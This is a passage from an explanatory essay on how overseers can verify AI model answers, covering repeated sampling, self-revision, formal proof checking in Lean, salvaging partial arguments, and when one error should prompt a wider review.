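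Averaging repeated estimates has the same weakness. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7%, compared with the 74–79% expected if the errors on each question had been independent and unbiased. Three rounds of discussion between copies of a model reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so an overseer who saw only the final estimates would have given their agreement too much weight.

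Asking different models is usually a better use of the same budget than asking one model repeatedly. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Liu found that the majority of 32 answers from one model was right 43% of the time, while one answer from each of four models gave 70%. Some of that gain could come from including better models, but panels of different models still did 12.5 to 16.7 points better when Liu matched the models for accuracy.

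### Showing the model its first attempt

Instead of starting again, an overseer can ask the model to check what it wrote. Early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two rounds of self-correction lowered GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic from 95.5% to 89.0%. Some earlier studies had reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

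More recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks, and revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect depends on how often revision repairs a wrong answer (the recovery rate), how often it spoils a right one (the harm rate), and how many answers were right to begin with:

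change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

When revising its answers to yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of the wrong ones but made 5.4% of the right ones wrong. Its accuracy fell about one percentage point from 89%. If the same rates held for answers with a 22% chance of being right, revision would raise accuracy by 26 points. Asking for a revision therefore makes more sense after a reviewer has found an error than as a routine step. But models may correct a smaller share of difficult errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate of three models corrected 16.7% of its own mistakes, the smallest share of the three.

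A model that can see its first attempt tends to repeat it, much as monitors follow a reference answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check those solutions before solving the problem themselves. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20%, and most models did worse even when the prompt said the solution was wrong. The strongest models lost much less. With one wrong solution in view, GPT-5's largest drop on four mathematics competitions was about six points.

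Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared different ways of retrying programming tasks that a small model had failed. With up to eight retries, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 75% of all the tasks when it received only the original question again, and 69% when it also saw its failed program. Adding the test results made no measurable difference. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% when they started afresh. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program disappeared in a model with 7 billion parameters.

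*AhaPro* (2026) tested two Qwen models on picture puzzles. Removing their earlier reasoning made them 32 and 39 percentage points less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one. They also changed some right answers to wrong ones. In the formula, a fresh start lowers *a* much more than it raises *r*.

An overseer who knows exactly what went wrong can still gain from showing the model its attempt. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model with its own wrong answer in view corrected it 23% of the time after a note that only gave the right answer, and 71% of the time when the note also explained why. But false explanations also led the model to abandon 20.5% of its right answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error presented as someone else's after missing the same error in their own output. These methods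 can help repair an answer, but an independent second opinion requires a new conversation that contains neither the first answer nor the objection to it, because a model that sees its first answer may only find new reasons for it.

### Code, measurement and formal proof

A second derivation doesn't have to be another piece of written reasoning. A very reliable second method is informative even if it often makes the same mistakes as the first. If it is right 99% of the time, agreement raises confidence from 22% to 98% even when a = 0.6, meaning that the two methods give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

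Running code removes arithmetic slips, but a program that divides pounds by 2 will still repeat the model's conversion error. When the answer is itself a program, an overseer can compare the outputs of several programs instead of reading their code. Liu ran models' solutions to coding problems on the same inputs. The programs passed separate tests 95% of the time when all their outputs matched, and 53% of the time when the outputs differed.

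Measuring again can test a calculation's inputs. If the first scale was faulty, every recalculation from its reading will give the same wrong dose. Weighing the child on another scale, in kilograms, would reveal the fault and avoid the conversion from pounds.

In mathematics, the strongest check is a formal proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in a precise language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Once the proof is accepted, an error in the accompanying English explanation is no reason to doubt the theorem.

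PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) is a recent example. PSI, a startup, used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be on random inputs, and published a complete version of the proof in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls a 2019 proof attempt that turned out to be fallacious, even though the conjecture was true.

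Formal checking also works for proofs that are too long to read. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months.

But Lean checks a proof only against the statement it was given, so a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns a class of formulas whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Under the conjecture, at least one input must have a certain minimum influence on the result, which depends on the formula's degree but not on the number of inputs. If the Lean version had let this minimum shrink as the number of inputs grew, Lean would have accepted a proof of a much easier theorem. Checking the statement is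 far less work than checking the proof, but it takes someone who understands the question. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that Jim Halverson also checked the proof and that the physicist Phiala Shanahan examined its Lean version.

### Saving part of a failed argument

Sometimes an overseer can avoid a full re-derivation because part of the argument still stands. One example is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years.

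Kempe showed that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He set that region aside, coloured the rest of the map, and put the region back. If its neighbours used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of connected regions. This works when the region has four neighbours. With five, he sometimes needed two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the second could undo the effect of the first.

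Heawood did not prove that some map needs five colours, so the theorem might still have been true. He also showed that Kempe's method proves five colours are enough for any map, because with five colours a single swap always works. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the original theorem, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Their proof still used Kempe's chains. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a formal proof checker could verify.

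A printer with five inks could have relied on Heawood's 1890 proof that five colours are enough for any map, without waiting until 1976 for the proof that four are enough. An overseer can likewise ask whether the sound part of a model's argument supports a weaker conclusion that is good enough. If a faulty step means that a calculation no longer shows the right dose to be exactly 300 mg, the remaining steps may still show that 300 mg is below the safe maximum. That would not be enough to prescribe 300 mg, but it might settle whether a child who has already taken it is in danger.

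Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, describe a program that generates five reasoning traces for a question, keeps the steps that several of them share, and builds a new argument from those steps. The idea is that correct steps tend to recur while flawed ones vary. The method improved accuracy on logic and mathematics problems, but it cannot remove a misconception that appears in most of the traces.

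### When to review the model's other answers

One flaw should prompt a wider review if its cause probably affected other answers. A guideline that the model invented could appear in every dose it calculated for that drug, and a wrong weight in a child's file could affect every drug for that child. An isolated slip in multiplication is much weaker evidence of errors in other answers. Rerunning the original question helps distinguish recurring errors from isolated ones. If the model converts pounds to kilograms by dividing by 2 instead of 2.2 in 15 out of 20 runs, it has probably done the same for other children.

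The overseer should also look at what the answers had in common when the model produced them. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that a model's knowledge does not change between runs. Knowledge therefore can't explain why the model gets two questions both right in some runs and both wrong in others. Something in the run must link them, such as a shared random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. If a worked example contains the faulty conversion, the overseer should start with the answers produced from that prompt.

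The cost calculation also shows how far a review should go. An answer already in use is worth checking if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by L, exceeds the cost of the check. With L = 300 and a cost of 10, any answer with more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong is worth checking. Suppose the model normally gets 1% of doses wrong, but the faulty conversion suggests that 10% of its doses for children weighed in pounds are wrong. Each dose for these children is worth checking at a cost of 10, but not at a cost of 40.

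If nobody knows how common the error is, the pharmacist can check a random sample first. If none of 20 doses is wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The pharmacist would need to find about 90 correct doses in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 3.3%. Doses with a narrow safety margin and no rounding have a larger L and are more likely to be wrong, so the pharmacist should check all of those without waiting for the sample.
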